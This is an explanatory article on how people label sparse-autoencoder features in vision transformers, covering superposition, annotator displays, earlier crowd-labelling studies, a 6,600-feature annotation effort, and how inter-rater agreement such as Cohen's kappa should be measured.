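# Human labelling of features in vision models: validity, subjectivity and the difficulty of automating it

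## What is a learned feature in a vision model, and what does labelling one involve?

Vision models are neural networks that take in images and produce an output, such as the name of the object in view. During training, a model learns the visual patterns it relies on and encodes them as numbers, so researchers who want to know what the patterns are must search for them afterwards. They look for a learned feature, an internal quantity that is high for some images and low for the rest. To label it, they collect the images where it is highest and write down what those images share. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), annotators did this by hand for about 6,600 features.

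### From an image to activations

Much of this labelling now concerns vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by changing the design behind language models as little as they could. A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, yields HW/P² patches. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches therefore yields 196.

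A patch enters the network as a list of its pixel values (768 numbers, for 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels). The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence of patch vectors. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and the classifier uses its final state to predict the image's class.

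The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the standard "Base" size. Each layer begins with an attention step, which adds information from other patches to each patch's vector. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each patch's vector separately using 3,072 intermediate units. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so each patch has a running total, known as the residual stream. In the early layers, the total for a patch on a dog's ear depends mostly on the ear's own pixels, but several layers later it can carry information about the whole dog.

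A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to a particular image or patch. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for units such as those in the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives some reason to expect individual units to line up with individual patterns. Some vision papers also call each coordinate of the residual stream a neuron. The architecture does not favour those coordinates over any other set of axes, so they are a weak baseline to compare features against.

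### Why single neurons are hard to label

Labelling neurons one by one works for only some of them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined an older image classifier, InceptionV1, and found neurons that respond cleanly to curves at one particular angle. They also describe another neuron, 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No subtle property unites the three, since images that researchers generated to activate the neuron show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

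Neurons like this are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. An annotator can still list the patterns, but the list is of limited use for tracing how the model works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible ones.

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time,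 it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction. The network can filter out this interference as long as few features occur together. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far this result carries over to large networks.

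Neurons can be polysemantic even when feature directions do not overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that rotating the directions away from the neuron axes is enough. For example, two neurons might represent cat along the direction (1, 1) and car along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to cats and to cars.

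On either account, the thing to label is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. From here on, "feature" means such a direction. A single interpretable neuron is the special case in which one unit has all the weight.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual tool for estimating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. A common version in vision work is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models from an older idea. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) still takes it as the starting point for vision. It consists of two formulas:

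$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector x holds the d numbers that represent one patch at one layer. The encoder, in the first line, subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each of the f features in the dictionary. This gives one score per feature, and f is usually several times larger than d. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The scores it keeps are the feature activations z.

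The decoder, in the second line, approximately reconstructs x from those few numbers. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its feature's column, sums the results and adds back the offset. For example, if k is 2 and the scores are 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.7 and −0.5, then z is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0), and the reconstruction is 3.1 times the second column plus 1.7 times the fourth, plus the offset. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and instead penalised the sum of the activations, which as a side effect shrank all of them towards zero.

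Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, expanded vectors of 768 numbers into dictionaries of 7,680 features and let 38 be active at a time. Some features in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% go dead until they added a second term to the training objective that trains dead features to reconstruct the leftover error. The reconstruction is never perfect, and no label covers the part it misses. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted an SAE if it left less than 15% of the variation in a layer's activity unexplained.

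*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a measure of whether the procedure yields units that a person can name. It scores each unit by how much the images that activate it resemble one another. In CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, the best original unit at each layer scored 0.01. With a close variant of the TopK SAE, the best feature at each layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units. A second design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, reached 0.86 at one layer with the same number of features. For example, one original unit responded to both cellphones and rulers, while an SAE feature responded to parrots. The gap overstates what a typical feature gains, because these scores are for the best units and features, and most of the original units were residual-stream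 coordinates rather than neurons.

The training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few parts. It does not measure whether a part corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so someone has to find that out by looking.

### What the annotator sees

Annotators look at a page of pictures rather than the vectors, and what is on the page limits what they can write.

Annotators label a feature mainly from its top examples, the images in a large collection that activate it most strongly. For features in the early layers, whole images are often useless, because the feature may fire on only one of 196 patches and the annotator can't tell which. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore also shows the top patches, cropped out of their images. It adds class names and the classes towards which the feature pushes the model, both of which help mostly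 in the late layers. Colin and colleagues instead showed nine top images, each with a heatmap marking where the feature fires.

Their participants also saw a synthetic image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to make one by starting from random noise, computing how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation, changing the pixels slightly, and repeating. Without constraints, this produces a noisy pattern that excites the unit but that people can't interpret, so practitioners add constraints that keep the image smooth or natural. Synthetic images help show what causes a unit to activate, because everything in them is there because it raised the activation, whereas photographs of dogs also contain grass, collars and sofas. But synthetic images can be hard to interpret, and the 6,600-feature study left them out on the grounds that they work less well than real images, especially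 in vision transformers. That objection may weaken, since *VITAL* (2025) describes a newer method that matches the statistics of real images and is supported by a user study.

### A rating, a category and a label

An annotator may produce any of three things from such a page, and papers do not always distinguish them. In the 6,600-feature study, for example, the top patches for feature 5 of layer 0 show L-shaped corners.

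An interpretability rating records whether the feature makes sense to the annotator. The study's scale was yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0), and a row of matching corners would presumably be rated yes. Two annotators can both answer yes with different patterns in mind, and neither has tested a description of the feature.

The labeller also assigns the feature to one of eleven categories defined by the study. The category "line" covers any linear or curvilinear structure within a patch, so it fits the corner well enough, but someone who saw the corner as a geometric figure could argue for "shape".

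The free-text label is the annotator's own description, here "L-shaped corner". Only the label implies a prediction, namely that the feature will fire on L-shaped corners and not elsewhere. The prediction is partly wrong. The researchers noticed that the feature does not fire when the corner spans several patches. "L-shaped corner within a single patch" would be more accurate, but an annotator could not have learned this from the top patches alone, since every one of them contains a whole corner.

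### Agreement and truth

A label can be judged by its reliability, the degree to which independent annotators agree on it, and its validity, the degree to which it correctly describes what the feature responds to. Reliability is much easier to measure because it needs only a second annotator, so researchers may be tempted to use it as a substitute for validity.

Annotators can agree on a false label if they all see the same misleading image. *Feature Visualization* provides an example. A simple synthetic image for one InceptionV1 neuron, unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, shows a pair of eyes beneath downward-curving edges. If ten annotators saw only that image, all ten might well write "top of a dog's head", and reliability would be perfect. But when the researchers generated a more varied set of images for the same neuron, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward. All of them shared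 the texture of fur, so the annotators' label would be wrong. One of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon, which was close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate it.

Colin and colleagues scored agreement and "plausibility" separately. They measured agreement by how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were, and plausibility by how well a description matched crops from the feature's top images. Plausibility is closer to validity, but it checks the label against the same nine images that participants saw when they wrote it. They also asked participants how confident they were, to catch what they call "confident misinterpretation". Confidence proved a poor guide, because of the six models they tested, the one whose features received the most confident descriptions also had the least agreement.

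Stronger evidence for a label has to come from outside the display of top examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, treat top examples only as suggestions, then ask whether the concept is reliably present whenever the feature fires, at low activations as well as high ones. Olah and colleagues tested their curve neurons by drawing artificial curves at many angles, rotating real images until the response faded, and rebuilding the detector by hand from their understanding of it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise presents vision features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. When there are thousands of labels to write, few are tested this thoroughly.

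### What rests on the labels

Explanations of how a vision model decides consist largely of labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes how a model recognises a Granny Smith apple, starting with "green colour" and moving through "round shape" and "round fruits" to a feature specific to the apple. The connections between these features are calculated, but the labels come from people looking at image patches, so if "round shape" is wrong, that step of the explanation is wrong too.

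Repairing a model can also depend on these labels. The same researchers found that the model's "freight car" feature drew on three earlier features, which they had labelled graffiti, container and wheel. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car, so they switched the graffiti feature off. They also switched off one misleading feature in each of six other classes, such as the bird feeder for hummingbirds. The model became better at telling images with only the misleading cue from images of the real thing (from 0.854 to 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while its overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848.

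Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well, and that only an intervention, such as switching the feature off, shows that it does. But switching it off does not show that the label is correct. If the feature labelled "graffiti" actually responded to any bright lettering on metal, switching it off could still have improved the freight-car score, but the engineer would not know to look for new mistakes on shop signs and delivery vans.

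## How have people labelled thousands of vision features by hand?

The first large efforts to label vision models by hand paid crowd workers online to label neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers labelled SAE features instead, and did the work themselves. They faced several of the same problems as the crowd studies, including how to show where in an image a unit fires and what to do with units that make no sense.

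### Tagging the units of a scene classifier

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two convolutional networks, an older design that slides small learned filters across the image. The networks had the same architecture, but one was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and the other to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers wanted to know whether the scene network had formed object detectors without being taught to recognise objects.

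To label a unit, workers needed to see which part of each photograph it responded to. To find that part, the researchers made about 5,000 copies of each image, covered a small square at a different place in each copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. In the scene network, units in the first layer depended on a region about 18 pixels wide, while units in the last convolutional layer depended on a region about 72 pixels wide. The researchers used these measurements to cut the images down to the parts that affected the unit.

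Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the 60 cut-down images that activated a unit most strongly. They named what the images had in common, marked any that did not fit, and put the concept into one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check workers' attention, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit the task only if they had marked all three as misfits.

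Zhou and colleagues defined a unit's precision as the percentage of images that fitted its label. If a worker wrote "lamp" and rejected 9 of the 60 images, the precision would be 85%. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and the researchers counted categories only among these. Colours and simple elements were more common in the early layers, while objects and scenes were more common in the late ones. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, they found 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a different type.

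Precision is a weak test of a label, because it is measured on the same images the worker used to write the label, and because a vague label fits more images than an exact one. Better evidence for the object labels came from a separate set of 8,220 images in which people had already outlined the objects. Many units fired where the outlines showed the object that workers had named. The researchers do not report how many workers labelled each unit or give any measure of reliability.

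### Describing 20,000 units in free text

Some units respond to things that have no short name. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a unit in a scene classifier that fires on grass near animals but not on grass elsewhere. Automatic methods at the time chose labels from a fixed list, which was unlikely to include that description. To train MILAN, a labeller that could write its own descriptions, the researchers needed human examples describing what parts of many scenes have in common. Ordinary photo captions were unsuitable because each describes one whole scene.

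The MILANNOTATIONS dataset covers about 20,000 units in seven models. For each unit, workers saw the 15 images that activated it most, with a mask highlighting the regions where its activation was in its highest 1%, and wrote down what those regions had in common. Three people described each unit, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions. To take part, workers had to have a record of accepted work and pass a short test.

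Nearly all the units come from convolutional networks, and almost half come from networks that generate images rather than classify them. The only vision transformer is DINO, a forerunner of the DINOv2 model that the Yonsei University researchers labelled in 2025. Hernandez and colleagues took the first 100 neurons from each of DINO's twelve MLP layers, and these 1,200 neurons make up about 6% of the dataset.

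MILANNOTATIONS keeps all three descriptions of a unit instead of merging them, so disagreements remain visible. Researchers outside the original team have also used the dataset. *DeViL* (2023), for example, describes another system for putting visual features into words, one version of which was trained on these descriptions.

### Judging whether a feature belongs to the object

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers to judge whether each feature was core or spurious, rather than to describe it. Core features are always part of the object, while spurious features only tend to appear with it, like the graffiti on freight cars. The aim was to find cases where a model recognises a class by spurious features.

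They used the neurons of a "robust" classifier, one trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because such neurons often match patterns that people can see. The layer they examined has 2,048 neurons, too many to check against every class, so for each class they kept the five with the largest average contribution to the prediction. They calculated this contribution by multiplying a neuron's average activation, over the images that the model assigned to the class, by the weight connecting the neuron to the class's score. With 232 classes, that left 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron.

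For each pair of a class and a neuron, workers saw five top images, heatmaps of where the neuron fired, and versions of the images altered to raise its activation further. The altered versions helped when the heatmap was ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image made clear that the neuron responded to the wires. Workers also saw a definition of the class and three sample photographs. They then decided whether the neuron was responding to part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority labelled 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious. These 160 pairs came from 93 classes.

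*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the procedure to the other 768 classes in ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train the classifier. This brought the total to 5,000 pairs, 630 of them spurious. In 15 classes, workers judged all five neurons spurious. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which describes the same extension, 137 people did the work for 10 cents a task and about $8 an hour. At those rates, a judgement took about 45 seconds.

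A verdict based on five images might not hold for the rest. Singla and Feizi therefore gathered, for each pair, the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most (about 5% of the class), and had workers compare the five with the lowest activation among these to the five with the highest. The same pattern appeared in both sets for 95% of pairs. In a similar check on all 5,000 pairs, the figure was 96% for core features but 87% for spurious ones. The top images are therefore a less reliable guide to spurious features, which someone repairing a model most needs to get right. The verdicts are also coarser than labels, since five workers can all answer "background" with different parts of the background in mind.

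### Sampling 6,600 features from three models

By 2025, several groups had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on vision transformers, but they had mostly looked at the late layers and shown a few good examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by six researchers at Yonsei University, covered every layer of three Base-size models. The supervised ViT was trained on images with class names, CLIP on images paired with text, and DINOv2 on images alone. The researchers trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer of each model, using ImageNet photographs, and then annotated 200 features per layer.

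The researchers labelled 200 features per layer in each of three models, for a total of 6,600. That implies eleven layers, but a Base-size transformer has twelve. The feature names also run only from L0 (layer 0) to L10, which the researchers call the final layer. They describe their coverage as "all layers" and do not explain the discrepancy. Most likely they labelled the residual stream after each of the first eleven layers and left out the output of the twelfth.

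The 200 features are a small sample of each dictionary. One feature in layer 8 of the supervised ViT is numbered 3,063, so that dictionary has at least 3,000 features, and the researchers annotated at most 7% of them. They do not say how they chose the 200. They drew features at random for a separate set of interpretability ratings, and if they did the same here, the sample should reflect the layer fairly well. A category that made up 20% of a layer's sample would then have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

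They also do not report how many people looked at each feature, only that they refined the interpretations through repeated cross-checking. MILANNOTATIONS has three independent descriptions of each unit, and Salient ImageNet has five independent verdicts for each pair, all from crowd workers. The 2025 annotations come from specialists who had trained the SAEs and rechecked their answers, but there is no published record of each annotator's initial judgements.

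### What whole images hide

Most vision studies show annotators only whole images, which don't help much when an early-layer feature fires on a single patch. For example, the top images for the L-shaped corner feature might be a window, a bookshelf and a street sign. An annotator who saw only the whole images could reasonably label the feature "rectangular objects" or conclude that it had no meaning. Cropping each image to the patch where the feature fires would show that they all contain a corner.

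Early-layer features had looked uninterpretable, but the researchers found that they consistently made sense at the level of patches. A rating of "uninterpretable" can therefore reflect how a feature was displayed rather than the feature itself. Models other than transformers also need cropped displays. The 18-pixel regions that Zhou and colleagues measured in their first layer are nearly the same size as a patch. The Yonsei researchers took their display from work on language models, where annotators see the tokens that activate a feature most strongly.

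In late layers, the whole image becomes useful again. A patch's vector now contains information from across the image, so the patch with the highest activation may show only a bit of fur or sky. The researchers also added two other aids. One is the class name that ImageNet gives to each top image. If every top image belongs to the class "Granny Smith", the annotator has a strong hint about what the feature represents.

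The other aid is the logit lens, which estimates how a feature affects the model's answer. The model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each class. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the feature's direction and lists the classes with the highest scores. This works best for late features, because the many layers after an early feature may change its direction greatly before it reaches the matrix.

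The researchers report that the extra material made features much easier to interpret, but the interpretations may not have been correct more often. Class names could even mislead annotators. The graffiti feature pushes the model towards "freight car", so a logit lens would probably list that class, and a hurried annotator might write "freight car" for a feature that responds to spray paint. The patches help prevent this mistake if the annotator gives them more weight than the list.

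### Eleven categories

The researchers acknowledge that sorting features is subjective and that two people might put the same feature in different categories. They wrote a definition for each category to keep their own decisions consistent.

| Category | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved structure appears within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle or rectangle, appears within a patch |
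| Colour | The patches share a colour, an abrupt change of colour or some other colour property |
| Texture | A texture or pattern repeats |
| Semantic | The images share a high-level concept, even if no single word describes it |
| Object | The feature picks out a concrete, identifiable thing, such as sky, ground, a dog or a dog's nose |
| Background | The feature covers everything except the main object |
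| Positional | The feature picks out a fixed place in the image, whatever is there |
| Miscellaneous | The patches clearly have something in common, but no category above fits it |
| Polysemantic | The patches or images form several groups with different meanings |
| Uninterpretable | Neither the patches nor the images have anything recognisable in common |

The last two categories in the 2025 scheme count labelling failures, which shows how much of a layer people could not label. Zhou and colleagues had excluded the roughly 40% of units whose labels fitted too few images, so their category figures describe only the units that people could label well.

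Many features are easy to place. A feature for green patches belongs under colour, and one for graffiti or bird feeders under object. The L-shaped corner goes under line or perhaps shape, because both definitions refer to a structure within a patch.

Feature 156 of layer 5 is harder to label. It fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animal, even ones that look very different. "Object" seems the natural label, because a forehead is a concrete body part and the definition of "object" includes a dog's nose. But the researchers also present this feature as evidence that the model learns general, abstract concepts, which is closer to their definition of "semantic".

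Some features don't clearly fit one category. Feature 509 of layer 3 fires on the left side of an object. It concerns position, but "positional" requires a fixed place in the image regardless of content, and an object's left side moves with the object. That leaves "semantic" or "miscellaneous". In DINOv2, feature 1203 of layer 4 detects background at the top and bottom of the image, which partly fits both "background" and "positional". An annotator who has to choose one category must leave out part of that description, which a label in words could include.

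### From colours to objects

In the supervised ViT, low-level categories such as colour and line are typical of the early layers, and objects become more prominent in deeper layers. DINOv2 and CLIP follow a similar pattern, although neither learned from class names the way the supervised model did.

The features the researchers traced for one photograph of a street sign show the same progression. In layer 0, a feature responds to the lettering as a pattern of stripes. Layers 1 and 2 have features for diagonal lines and curves, and features for letters and numerals appear from layer 3 onwards. A feature for wide boards appears in layer 8 and one for signboards in layer 9. The example is neater than most would be, because the researchers chose it and knew what the photograph showed when they interpreted the features.

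The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and their features generally received lower interpretability ratings than those at either end of the network. Some of these features respond to things that people see but rarely name, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. The researchers identified them only with considerable effort.

The shift from colours to objects is probably real, because Zhou and colleagues had found it eleven years earlier in convolutional networks. They studied neurons instead of SAE features, and used untrained workers instead of specialists and different categories. Random sorting mistakes would also weaken such a trend rather than create it, so the trend can be real even if many individual labels are wrong.

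Its size is less certain, because some mistakes may not be random. Class names and the logit lens are most informative in the late layers, where they could lead annotators to label a doubtful feature "object". The researchers describe their interpretability ratings as blind, but they do not mention hiding the layer from annotators who were choosing categories, and anyone familiar with earlier work would expect objects to appear in late layers. The three models may also resemble one another partly because all the SAEs were trained on ImageNet photographs.

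### Are the annotations available?

The researchers suggested that others use their annotations to develop and test automatic labelling methods, and they promised to release the full set with their code and SAEs. It is unclear whether they have. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the published text still describes the release as a future plan. Junhyeok Kim, one of its two lead authors, lists the paper on a personal website without mentioning a dataset.

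No later paper appears to have used the 6,600 labels. Other researchers do not have access to them and can judge them only from the published examples and the Yonsei team's checks. Later papers have used MILANNOTATIONS, but its labels describe neurons, few of which are from vision transformers.

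## What do a user study and cross-checking show about the labels?

In their discussion of limitations, the Yonsei researchers say they validate their interpretations "through a user study and cross-checking". In the user study, people judged whether features made sense to them. In the cross-checking, the team reviewed and revised its own interpretations. Neither step measured how many of the 6,600 labels are right.

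### The blind rating test

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares SAE features with the network's own neurons in a user study. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 random displays, some of features and some of neurons, and raters did not know which they were seeing. A rater answered whether the display was interpretable with yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0), and added a brief explanation. The procedure comes from earlier studies of language-model features.

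The researchers rated displays themselves, but their knowledge of the field might have biased them, so they repeated the test with 16 undergraduate and graduate students who had no specialist knowledge of interpretability. The students saw the same kind of display. The researchers recruited them through an online community platform and paid them the minimum wage for about two hours' work.

Both groups rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. A lucky choice of displays is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference. The standard error is also small, at most 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 for the average rating of a layer's features, if about half of the 640 displays showed features.

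Ratings dipped in the middle layers, where the researchers found the features more abstract. The display may also contribute to the dip, because cropped patches help most with early features and class information helps most with late ones. A layer scores 0.5 if every display is a "maybe", but also if half the displays are obvious and half are meaningless, so the average doesn't show what kind of difficulty raters had.

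The students' ratings are good evidence that the advantage of features over neurons isn't just wishful thinking by the people who trained the SAEs. The comparison may have favoured the features, though, because the "neurons" were presumably coordinates of the residual stream, which are a weak baseline.

The students did not check the labels or the categories. Most of the features they rated probably had no label, because the researchers chose features for the rating test separately from the 200 they annotated in each layer. If both samples were random, only about 20 of the roughly 320 features rated in a layer of 3,000 would also have been annotated.

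Even where the samples overlap, two students could both say yes with different patterns in mind. Their brief explanations might have shown this, but the researchers report only the average ratings.

### What cross-checking can and cannot do

The paper describes cross-checking in a single sentence, as an iterative process meant to reduce subjectivity and labelling errors. It does not explain who checked whose work, how many rounds there were or how many labels changed.

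Cross-checking probably makes the final labels more accurate than the first drafts. It can catch slips, such as "left" written for "right", or a feature filed under "shape" that by definition belongs under "line". It can also make the wording consistent, so that one annotator's "stripes" and another's "striped pattern" become the same label. Annotators who discuss a feature may combine what they have noticed into a better description than either had alone.

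However, annotators who confer are no longer independent. Suppose one files the animal-forehead feature under "object" and another under "semantic". If they discuss it and settle on "semantic", the dataset won't show that two careful people initially disagreed. If they settled every such case, their final agreement would be 100%, whether they had initially agreed on 95% of features or 55%. The outcome may also depend on who is more senior or more confident.

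To measure reliability, researchers have to record each person's answers before anyone confers. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study in an unrelated field, two authors separately coded all 100 videos using the same written codebook. They used one author's codes as the dataset and the other's only to calculate agreement. The Yonsei team could have done the same with its written category definitions and still held its discussions afterwards.

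### Similar averages are not agreement

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that researchers and students reached the same overall conclusion about features and neurons. The conference checklist attached to the published version adds that the graph of results has error bars, which show the uncertainty in an average. The paper does not report how often two raters gave the same answer for the same display, how often students agreed with researchers on individual displays, or how often two annotators chose the same category.

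Two raters can have the same average and still disagree about many individual features. Suppose they judge 100 features. One says yes to features 1 to 70 and no to the rest, while the other says no to features 1 to 30 and yes to the rest. Both say yes to 70 features, an average of 0.70, but they agree on only 40.

The students' ratings may not allow a good estimate of agreement. With 640 displays in each of eleven layers, one model would produce 7,040 displays. If the 16 students split the whole set evenly, each had 440 to rate in two hours, or about 16 seconds per display. That would have left little time for two students to rate the same display. The researchers do not report how they divided the work.

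### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters did judge the same 200 features, answering only yes or no:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| **Rater A: no** | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

They agree on 164 of the 200 features, or 82%. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the pictures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general reference work, calls raw agreement inadequate for this reason. The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

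$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater says yes to 84% of features and no to 16%, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.84 × 0.84 of the features and both say no to 0.16 × 0.16. Adding these gives a p_e of about 0.73. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, people generally consider agreement acceptable when kappa is above 0.6.

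In the table, when one rater says yes, the other agrees 89% of the time, but when one says no, the other agrees only 44% of the time. The two raters therefore agree reliably on the easy features but not on the doubtful ones.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs of annotators labelled 485 app reviews and agreed on about 95% of them, but kappa indicated only moderate agreement. This happens when one answer is much more common than the other, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. The study recommends reporting kappa together with raw agreement and a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently.

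For the 200 features above, AC1 is about 0.75. Kappa would also have been higher, at 0.64, if the raters had disagreed on the same 36 features but agreed on "yes" for half of the other 164 and "no" for the other half. A single kappa value therefore depends on the mix of features as well as the raters. The low kappa is still informative in feature labelling, because researchers use the "no" verdicts to decide which features to avoid.

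The Yonsei ratings had a middle option, so a weighted kappa is the appropriate measure of agreement. With the commonly used quadratic weights, a disagreement between yes and no counts four times as much as one between yes and maybe.

Kappa for the eleven categories would need to be calculated separately for each layer, because annotators can agree just by knowing which layer a feature comes from. Two annotators who never looked at the pictures, and labelled every early feature "colour" and every late one "object", would have a kappa of 1 across the whole network.

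### What other studies report

Some recent work on language models does measure agreement between people. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote words such as "cute". Two researchers with experience of SAEs reviewed the agent's descriptions of 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the automatic system's scores.

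The raters judged how plausible each description of the connection was on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa was 0.84, and their ratings were within one point of each other on 92.5% of features. When Liu and colleagues reduced the ratings to pass or fail, kappa was 0.83.

The two researchers also labelled the connection for each feature as "equivalent" if the feature promoted the same concept that activated it, "shift" if it promoted a different but related one, or "break" if there was no coherent connection. They agreed on this label for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.58. Liu and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate on the standard scale that *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* uses.

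The two must also have used the labels in different proportions, because if the proportions had been the same, chance agreement would have been at least one in three and kappa could not have exceeded 0.55.

Sorting vision features into eleven categories is more like choosing one of these labels than like rating plausibility, so the lower figure is the better guide to what the Yonsei annotators might have achieved. It could still be too optimistic, because the raters were specialists who had only three labels to choose from and a finished description in front of them. Liu and colleagues also chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high automatic scores. This ensured a mix of good and bad cases, which raters agree on more easily than a run of similar ones.

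In *C2R*, another language-model study, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators describe 30 features and predict whether each would fire on new text. The annotators' predictions matched those of an AI judge 97.3% of the time. When the researchers scored each feature by how accurate the predictions were, however, the correlation between human and AI scores averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. These figures support using the AI judge as a substitute for people. The paper does not report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

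Such figures are scarce for vision models. Colin and colleagues measured how similar people's descriptions of a feature were, but their scores aren't comparable with kappa.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports very low agreement between people. Nine evaluators rated two interpretability systems on seven criteria, including comprehensibility and correctness. One system was for a convolutional network and the other for a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input and reconstructs it. For the autoencoder system, pairs of evaluators gave the same score 32% of the time and were within one point 78% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

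The researchers attribute this to consistent differences in how strictly people with different expertise scored, and they treat the 78% as a sign of underlying agreement. That figure is weak evidence, because evaluators who picked at random among three neighbouring scores would also come within one point of each other 78% of the time, and would match exactly 33% of the time. If differences in strictness were the explanation, the evaluators should still have ranked the items in a similar order. A rank correlation between their scores would show whether they did.

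None of these studies measured how reliable hand-written labels are for SAE features in a vision transformer, so the reliability of the Yonsei annotations remains unknown. But the studies suggest that assuming high reliability would be unsafe.

### How to test the labels themselves

A direct test could start by having new annotators label a random tenth of the features, 20 from each layer of each model. They would write a label and choose a category for each feature without seeing the originals. If they chose the original category 70% of the time, a sample of 660 would put the true rate within about 3.5 percentage points. Showing them different images from those the first annotators saw would help, because the same image might mislead both groups, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the labels are valid.

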